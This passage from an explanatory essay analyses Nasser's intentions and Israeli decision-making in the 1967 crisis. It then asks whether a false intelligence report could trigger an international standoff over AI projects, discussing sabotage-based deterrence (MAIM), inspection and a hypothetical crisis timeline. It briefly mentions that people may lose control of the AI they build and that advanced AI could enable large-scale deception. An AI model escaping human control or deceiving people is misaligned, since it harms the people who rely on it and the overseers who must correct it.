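The Israeli reactor at Dimona was among Amer's targets, so some writers have wondered whether it was the real reason for the crisis. Elbahtimy (2018) examined this question in *Missing the mark*, using mainly Arabic sources, including first-hand accounts of Egyptian decisions. He found that Egypt had long worried about Israel's nuclear ambitions, but that this concern played only a marginal role in its path to war. Egyptian officers studied a plan to attack the reactor but never carried it out. He attributes the war to miscalculation, not to a deliberate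 plan to destroy the reactor.

The order of events supports him. If Egypt had wanted above all to bomb Dimona, it would have done better to attack without warning. Instead it marched its army through Cairo and closed the strait, which gave Israel time to mobilise and put its air defences on alert.

Israeli leaders took the danger to Dimona much more seriously than Egyptian leaders did. The Nonproliferation Review's *New Research Examines the Nuclear Dimensions of the 1967 Middle East War* (2019) contrasts Elbahtimy's findings with Cohen's research on Israel. Cohen argues that during the crisis Israel hurried to assemble one or two nuclear devices and drew up a preliminary plan for a demonstration explosion. Israeli leaders therefore knew they could lose much more than a reactor in an attack on Dimona, which Egyptian leaders apparently did not realize.

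The reconnaissance flights over Dimona made the Israelis more anxious. But the pilots flew so fast and high that they could barely see the site, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. Mordechai Hod, the commander of Israel's air force, did not believe that Egypt could damage the reactor. Ezer Weizman, the army's head of operations, still demanded immediate action from Eshkol on 26 May. Eshkol reminded him that Eban was in Washington and asked whether he wanted to start a war without coordinating with the Americans.

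### Waiting for Israel to begin

Heikal's article shows how an Egyptian leader could expect war and still refuse to start it. He argued that Egypt had already achieved its aims without fighting, and that Israel would attack because it could respond only with force. "Let Israel begin," he wrote. "Let our second blow then be ready." He thought Egypt should absorb the first attack for the sake of international opinion and then win.

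Karsh adds military reasons for waiting. The troops in Sinai were still digging in, forces from other Arab states had not finished deploying in Jordan, and the allies needed time to coordinate their plans. Nasser also feared that if Egypt attacked first, the United States would fight for Israel. All but the last of these reasons would have weakened as preparations advanced, so a promise in late May not to fire first did not necessarily cover the whole summer.

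Nasser also thought that Egypt would lose little by waiting. On 30 May, according to Karsh, he assured King Hussein that an Israeli air strike would destroy no more than 15 to 20 per cent of Egypt's aircraft. Egypt had 419 warplanes, so a 20 per cent loss would have left it with about 335, nearly as many as the 350 that Israel had by one count. On that estimate, waiting for Israel to strike first was a reasonable policy. But when Israel attacked, it destroyed 304 of the warplanes and left Egypt with 115.

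Nasser's promise not to fire first was probably sincere, but it is weak evidence that he wanted peace. His plan to send his vice-president, Zakaria Mohieddin, to Washington on 7 June is somewhat better evidence. But Karsh thinks Nasser did not intend to give ground and planned the visit only to corner Israel. Johnson's envoy Robert Anderson, who met Nasser on 31 May, did report that Nasser showed no sign of backing down and spoke confidently about the outcome of a war.

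But a leader who simply wanted to fight had little need for talks in Washington. The visit makes most sense as an attempt to get the Americans to accept what Egypt had already done, including closing the strait. It supports the claim that Nasser wanted a political victory, and gives little reason to think he would have reopened the strait.

In a speech on 23 July, Nasser said he had warned his commanders in early June to expect an Israeli attack within 48 to 72 hours. Karsh takes this as a sign that Nasser approached war knowingly. But by the time of the speech, Nasser had reason to show that his generals had ignored good advice. If he was so certain of an attack, it is also hard to see why he still planned to send a vice-president abroad on 7 June.

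### What Rabin and Begin said later

Writers who doubt that Egypt meant to attack often quote two Israelis who took part in the decisions of 1967. Rabin told *Le Monde* in February 1968 that he did not believe Nasser had wanted war. The two divisions that Nasser sent into Sinai on 14 May were too few for an offensive, he said, and both sides knew it. Menachem Begin joined the Israeli cabinet a few days before the war and later became prime minister. He told Israel's National Defence College in August 1982 that the Egyptian troop concentrations in Sinai did not prove that Nasser was really about to attack, and that Israel had decided to attack him.

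Rabin knew the Israeli intelligence on Egypt, so his opinion deserves respect. But his argument about the two divisions applies only to the start of the crisis. By June, Egypt had several more divisions in Sinai, and Amer had prepared an attack.

Begin had a political reason to call 1967 a war of choice. Israel had invaded Lebanon that summer, and he was arguing that a country could be right to go to war while it still had alternatives. In the same speech he called the 1967 war one of self-defence "in the noblest sense". His claim about Egypt was also narrower than people who quote him often suggest. He said the troop concentrations did not prove that an attack was coming, which leaves open what Nasser intended. Both remarks count against the claim that Nasser was about to attack, but they do not settle whether he knowingly risked war by closing the strait.

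### Was another war inevitable?

Karsh calls another Arab-Israeli war "a foregone conclusion". He borrows the historian A. J. P. Taylor's comparison of wars to road accidents, which have both a general cause and particular ones. For Karsh, the general cause was the Arab refusal to accept a Jewish state, and the Soviet warning helped determine only the timing. He points to the Arab summits of 1964, where Nasser won support for a long-term strategy of building up Arab strength before a decisive confrontation with Israel.

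That strategy is good evidence of lasting hostility, but it is also evidence against a plan for war in 1967. Nasser wanted to wait until the Arabs were stronger, and in May 1967 about a third of his army was in Yemen. Karsh himself writes that an unexpected sequence of events disrupted the long-term strategy.

Parker partly agrees with Karsh. He wrote that a third war had looked inevitable "sooner or later, with the emphasis on the later". He thought it came early mainly because Egypt miscalculated, but also because of Syria's policies, Israel's habit of retaliation and Israel's failure to reach an understanding on the disputed land. Parker is more convincing than Karsh on the war of 1967, because the general cause explains why Egypt and Israel were enemies but not why they fought that June. If the crisis had passed, a later war might have been fought under different leaders and with a different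 result, or might never have happened.

### Risking a war and wanting one

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether someone who knowingly risks a war intends it. In her chapter on Egypt in *The 1967 Arab-Israeli War*, edited by Louis and Shlaim (2012), Laura James argues that Nasser made war "neither by accident nor by design". In her account, he mainly sought political gains but knew that his actions carried a high risk of fighting. The American diplomat Roy Atherton, whom the historian Dina Rezk quotes, said in 1990 that Nasser had wanted the fruits of victory without having to fight for them.

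Nasser probably accepted the risk of war without trying to bring it about. If Israel had accepted the closure of the strait, he would have had his victory, and there is little sign that he would then have attacked. Amer may have wanted to attack anyway.

Glickman objects that historians who absolve Nasser rely too much on his own denials after the war. He quotes the historian Elie Kedourie, who wrote that threatening force is not different in principle from using it. Kedourie's argument is fair as a judgment of blame, since a leader who knowingly brings his country close to war is responsible for much of what follows. It is less helpful for judging intent, because a leader may threaten force in the hope of not having to use it.

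Oren argues that Nasser had welcomed tension with Israel in the years before 1967 but did not want war until Egypt was fully ready. When the Soviet warning came, Nasser used it as a pretext to send his army into Sinai. This argument and Oren's later account of an attack that Egypt nearly launched could both be true, because Egypt's leaders were much more confident on 26 May than they had been two weeks earlier.

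Brown thought Nasser "surely had not intended to seek a showdown" in 1967. Parker was sure that miscalculation was central to what happened. He wrote that Nasser judged the odds of war correctly "but not the odds on victory and defeat". Parker's account corrects a common picture of Nasser as a leader who did not see the war coming.

### An inadvertent war?

In a 1991 study, the political scientist Janice Gross Stein called the 1967 war inadvertent, meaning that neither side planned it when the crisis began. She attributed it to miscalculated escalation, in which a leader takes a series of steps to gain something short of war but misjudges how the other side will respond. The Wilson Center's *The 1967 Six-Day War* opens with a similar view, which it describes as the conventional one among historians. In this view, neither Eshkol nor Nasser expected or sought a war in early 1967, but a series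 of missteps led them into one.

Popp rejects this account. As Kurtulus summarises him, he concludes that Israel chose to fight and did not enter the war by mistake. He is right that the Israeli cabinet made a deliberate decision on 4 June, but a war can begin inadvertently even if one government finally chooses it. Egypt could have taken its steps without planning a war, and Israel could then have decided that it preferred war to accepting the results.

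Stein's term fits the first week of the crisis better than what followed. When the Egyptian army entered Sinai, Nasser could reasonably hope to repeat his success of 1960. But he later discussed the odds of war with his colleagues and closed the strait anyway, knowingly making war likely even though he had not chosen it.

### What could Israel infer at the time?

Israel's leaders had to decide without the memoirs and documents that historians now use. They could see an Egyptian army in Sinai, a closed strait and a growing Arab alliance, and they heard Nasser say that Egypt was ready for a general war. They did not know whether he had forbidden a first strike. Knowing that he had would not have ruled out an attack, because he could have changed his mind or Amer could have acted without him.

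On 27 May, Israeli officials told Walworth Barbour, the American ambassador in Tel Aviv, that Nasser had "crossed his Rubicon" and that they expected a surprise air attack at any moment, according to Barbour's telegram, published by the U.S. State Department. They cited intercepted Egyptian messages and important intelligence from the previous few hours. They were also frightened because the Israeli air force had failed to stop four MiGs that flew over Israel the day before. When Barbour replied that the American assessment was the opposite, they said it was out of date.

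Barbour thought the officials were emotional but sincere. He also saw that the army was pressing Eshkol hard for permission to attack, so its officers had a reason to present the evidence in the most alarming way. They feared that an Egyptian strike on their airfields would leave Israel unable to respond. Arieh Levavi, the director general of the foreign ministry, suggested that the United States secretly send an officer to compare estimates with the Israeli military, and Barbour supported the idea.

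The timing makes these fears look more reasonable. Barbour met the officials late that morning, a few hours after Amer's aircraft were due to take off. If the intercepted messages concerned Amer's preparations, the Israelis had real evidence of a planned attack but did not know that it had been called off. The Americans were right that Egypt would not attack, but they may have been wrong about what Amer was doing.

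The Americans had judged Egypt's intentions mostly from the position of its forces. *American Diplomacy on the Eve of War* (Rostow, 2007) records Parker saying at a symposium that American diplomats had no sources close to Nasser. *CIA Analysis of the 1967 Arab-Israeli War* (Robarge, 2005), an article in the CIA's own journal, presents the agency's work on the war as an intelligence success. That success did not come from knowing what Nasser was thinking. A defensive deployment on the ground also could not rule out an attack from the air.

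By early June, Israel had less reason to expect an attack within hours. Kurtulus argues that its strike was therefore not pre-emptive, because it did not forestall an imminent attack. The crisis had eased after 23 May, when Israel sent Eban abroad and put off military action. Israel had also put its aircraft in concrete shelters, where Egypt could not easily destroy them. He notes that Israel sent 30,000 reservists home before the war, though this may have been partly a trick. Israel had also prepared a limited operation to seize Gaza and trade it for the reopening of the strait, which would be an odd plan if it expected a full-scale invasion.

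His argument is stronger for 5 June than for 27 May. Barbour's telegram shows that the crisis was still acute four days after the date Kurtulus chose as its turning point, and that Israeli officials did not think their airfields were safe. But they may have exaggerated the danger to win American support. A few days before the war, Chaim Herzog, the chief military spokesman, strongly doubted that the Egyptians could get through Israel's air defences.

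In its decision to go to war, the Israeli cabinet said that the armies of Egypt, Syria and Jordan were deployed for an attack on several fronts that threatened Israel's existence. The cabinet could reasonably conclude that Egypt would keep the strait closed and its army in Sinai, and that the Arab forces around Israel would become stronger. It had much weaker evidence that Nasser had decided to attack. Israel's leaders did not need to believe that he had in order to go to war, because they had already said they would fight over the strait, and their generals expected to win.

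## Could a false report about a rival start a standoff over AI?

A false report could start a standoff over AI if governments came to see a rival's AI project as a reason to attack. Some strategists expect this, and one well-known proposal relies on threats of sabotage to keep the peace. Such a report would be harder to disprove than the Soviet warning of 1967, because satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what its computers are working on.

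The comparison with May 1967 is only an analogy, and writers on this danger usually compare AI with the atomic bomb or the Cuban missile crisis instead. The analogy is limited mainly because Egypt and Syria had a treaty that made an Israeli invasion of Syria a reason for war. Governments have no similar understanding about AI, and a false report is less dangerous if nobody has promised to act on it.

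### Why a government might attack an AI project

Some people fear a standoff over superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly all mental work. Katzke and Futerman (2024) set out the reasoning in *The Manhattan Trap* in order to argue against a race to build it. If the first country to build such a system could disable its enemies' nuclear weapons, those enemies would have to stop the project before it was finished, because afterwards they could no longer threaten to retaliate. They might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres or chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited.

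On this reasoning, a government has to act on intelligence about an unfinished system, because waiting for certain proof would mean waiting until the system is finished. Better secrecy does not remove the danger either. Katzke and Futerman point out that rivals who can spy on a project can steal its research and keep up, but they may decide to attack if their spies cannot get in.

Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back as long as it believes the other is doing the same. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If *p* is the chance that the rival is holding back, then holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine.

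With those numbers, a false report would have to be very convincing to start a race. But if mutual restraint were worth only 3, *p* would have to be above one half, and a single alarming report could push it below that.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose using this danger to deter countries from racing. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It works in four steps:

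1. Each country spies on its rivals' AI projects.
2. It judges whether any of them is a bid for dominance that it cannot accept.
3. If so, it disables the project, by covert sabotage or cyberattack if possible and by bombing data centres as a last resort.
4. Because every country expects this, none of them starts such a project.

Mutual assured destruction relies on a threat to retaliate after an attack, whereas under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) a country acts first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) confirm in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the trigger is a rival's perception of an imminent threat. A false report can therefore lead to sabotage even if the accused country has done nothing.

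False reports also weaken the fourth step. Suppose a country that races has an 80 per cent chance of being sabotaged, and one that holds back has a 10 per cent chance because of false alarms. Holding back lowers the risk by 70 percentage points. If false alarms raise the second figure to 50 per cent, holding back lowers the risk by only 30 points, so the country has much less reason to do it.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that threats of sabotage can be stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it. Critics doubt that countries will see enough. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *Refining MAIM* argues that the red lines proposed for sabotage threats are unclear and that nobody can monitor them. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers will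 know when a rival is close to superintelligence.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, describes a hypothetical false alarm. American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service. They order sabotage, and China retaliates. Arnold also describes how each side might decide to attack first because it expects the other to attack if it suspects a breakthrough.

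Hendrycks and his co-authors recognise part of this problem. In their original proposal, they accept that rumours alone can cause fear, and suggest inspections so that countries do not have to rely on spying. Replying to Arnold, Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility could lead to early or mistaken attacks, but say this would be true of any race to superintelligence. They recommend agreed red lines, continuing talks, and escalating responses, starting with mild ones.

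They are right that the danger would exist without MAIM. But a country that has publicly promised to sabotage certain projects may feel bound to act when someone reports one, much as Nasser felt pressure to act because of his pact with Syria. Their ladder also works badly after a false report. They say that, if other communication fails, a country can use a mild attack to signal that a rival has crossed a line. A rival that has crossed no line would probably see only an unprovoked attack.

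*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats to attack. A false report could not then trigger an attack that a government had already promised, though frightened governments could still decide to attack.

### Fear of a first strike

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) describes three dangers of such a race: a rival may win it, it may cause a war, and people may lose control of the AI they build. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find an enemy's nuclear submarines and mobile missiles, or make a missile defence that nothing gets through. Others think countermeasures would defeat such attempts. Rendall and colleagues argue that even an unjustified fear of a first strike might make states "quick on the trigger in a crisis".

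They also give reasons to doubt that a state would start a war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a cyberattack might fail to stop the project. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China, the two leading AI powers and both nuclear-armed, going to war over what looks like harmless activity, citing work that includes Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise admitted in 2025 that most people did not yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but expected this to change.

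These doubts apply more to a deliberate war than to a standoff. In May 1967, Egypt could start a crisis by moving its army, without deciding to go to war. A government that received a report about a rival's AI project could also take steps short of war, such as putting its cyber forces on alert or cutting off the rival's supply of chips. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would worsen tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

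### Misjudged rivals

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) uses the atomic bomb as a warning to any government that tries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks. Several scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, later came to believe that the project had lacked caution largely because of wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress. The project had accepted a small risk that its first test would ignite the atmosphere.

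The argument is stronger for Germany than for the Soviet Union. Fear of a German bomb helped to start the American project, and Germany turned out to be nowhere near having one. But the Americans learned this from captured papers in late 1944 and carried on, so the mistake better explains why the project began than why it continued. American intelligence made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in August 1949, years earlier than expected.

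Hastings-Woodhouse argues that Western observers have also overestimated Chinese AI. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which prompted talk of a new "Sputnik moment" and made American technology shares fall sharply. Later analysis suggested that the model's performance was predictable from existing trends. Analysts also disputed whether DeepSeek had accurately reported its low training cost.

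In an AI Frontiers essay, Arnold treats the same episode as a failure to notice real progress. Senior American officials and many leading developers said R1 had surprised them, which suggests that the intelligence agencies had given no clear warning. Both accounts can be right, because people who had paid too little attention to DeepSeek before January could easily have read too much into its success afterwards.

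In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues thought it far from clear that China was racing to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States created and spread almost all of the story of such a race. They also compare the lobbying, much of which comes from technology companies, with past cases in which groups with inside information exaggerated foreign threats for their own benefit. But Rendall and colleagues rely mainly on what China says and does in public, so they cannot rule out a secret project.

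A mistaken belief that a rival is racing to build AI can also start a real race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a country that starts racing gives its rival a reason to race too. The rival's response then looks like proof that the first country was right, just as Israel's mobilisation in late May 1967 seemed to confirm the Soviet warning.

Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a government keep the people who track rivals separate from those who build its own AI. The builders might otherwise exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. Separating them would remove one source of bias, but the analysts would still need reliable signs of a rival's progress to observe.

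### What can outsiders check?

A large military mobilization was hard to hide in 1967. A person by a road could count an army's vehicles, and a large call-up of reservists would have emptied Israeli workplaces. A very large AI project is also hard to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the most advanced AI development needs billions of dollars' worth of equipment, in buildings that give off too much heat to build underground easily. Katzke and Futerman add that outsiders can monitor electricity use, supply chains and researchers' activities.

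These signs show how much computing power a country has, but not how the country uses it. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, which helps them tell a power programme from a weapons programme. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that inspectors at a data centre would find no physical trace to distinguish permitted from forbidden computing. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful because they think a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That seems doubtful while the same companies use similar chips to train new models and to run chatbots for customers.

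| What a government wants to know | What outsiders may observe | What would still be uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing power a rival has | Buildings, heat, electricity use, chip purchases | What the rival is using it for |
| Whether a training run, the long computation that produces a model, is under way | Changes in electricity use, leaks from staff, the results of spying | How capable the model will be, since better methods can get more from the same chips |
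| How good an unreleased model is | Leaks, or published reports by evaluators with inside access | The evidence that the company withholds |

Leading Chinese companies increasingly publish their models openly, as Arnold notes in the AI Frontiers essay, so outsiders can study them. But a company can also keep a model for its own use. Hastings-Woodhouse expects AI companies to have very strong reasons to use future models to speed up their own research. A foreign government might learn of an unreleased model only through spying or a leak.

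Outside evaluators may learn more but might not be free to publish it. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic have commissioned independent organisations such as METR to evaluate their most advanced models. Such an evaluator could report that a company's AI was improving much faster than before, but the company could remove the supporting evidence because it might help competitors.

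The company would have an understandable reason to withhold its best evidence, but a foreign government would then see an alarming conclusion without that evidence and could suspect that the hidden part is even worse. A more open report might ease that suspicion but would also give rivals useful research, so companies and governments have to weigh reassurance against secrecy.

Better tools may make inspection more useful. Hastings-Woodhouse describes proposals to build controls into AI chips, so that a chip would need a licence to run or would not work in a large cluster. In a study, the research organisation RAND judged this possible but thought it might take several years. According to another proposal, convincing prototypes of a more flexible device would take an estimated 18 months of concerted work.

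Such controls might arrive just as large data centres become less important. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, better methods and chips, and training spread over many sites, will eventually let developers make advanced systems without huge data centres. Outsiders would then lose their most visible sign of advanced AI development.

### A report from an ally

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government that wrongly believes a rival is training its most advanced system in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its work. The government considers a missile strike, which could lead to nuclear war. The hypothetical below adds an ally who passes on the false report. Country A has said it will not let any rival use AI systems to design more powerful ones without human supervision. Country B is not doing this.

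| Day | What happens | What could stop the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An ally tells A that B has started a secret training run of this kind, which will finish in three weeks. The ally has only one informant and does not say so. | A asks about the source and whether anyone has confirmed the report. |
| 3 | Satellite images show the data centre giving off more heat. A's analysts take this as confirmation, but B has only launched a new service for consumers. | **Inspection:** experts acceptable to both sides examine records of what the chips have been doing. |
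| 5 | A puts its cyber forces on alert and demands that B stop. | **A condition for standing down:** A announces that it will end the alert if the inspectors find no such run. |
| 8 | B fears an attack and moves some of its work to a secret site. A takes this as proof of guilt. | Inspection could still work, but B would now have to reveal the second site. |
| 12 | A blocks B's imports of chips. | A clean inspection is no longer enough, because B also wants the blockade lifted. |

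The evidence on day 3 supports the ally's report less than it seems to. More heat would be likely whether B was training a forbidden system or serving more customers, so the images do little to show which is true. The ally may also be honest but mistaken, or someone may have deceived it. Rendall and colleagues warn that advanced AI could make large-scale deception easier, including by third parties outside the dispute.

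Inspection would work best on day 3, before either government has made a public demand. But A and B would need to agree beforehand who the inspectors are and which records they may see, or they could spend the three weeks arguing about access. Inspectors who could only walk through the building would see rows of machines and learn very little about the training run.

A should make standing down conditional on what the inspectors find, not on whether B releases a powerful new model by the end of the three weeks. In 1967 the predicted dates for an Israeli attack passed without one, which was evidence against the Soviet report. A would learn much less from B releasing nothing, because B could have finished a model and kept it secret.

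A would also have to accept the result if the inspectors found nothing. Egypt kept its army in Sinai after its own chief of staff had found no Israeli build-up, and A's leaders could decide that the inspectors had missed something. This would be harder if A had publicly promised before the inspection to end its alert if nothing was found, because other governments would know what it had promised. The promise would also let A's leaders end the alert without seeming to give in to B.
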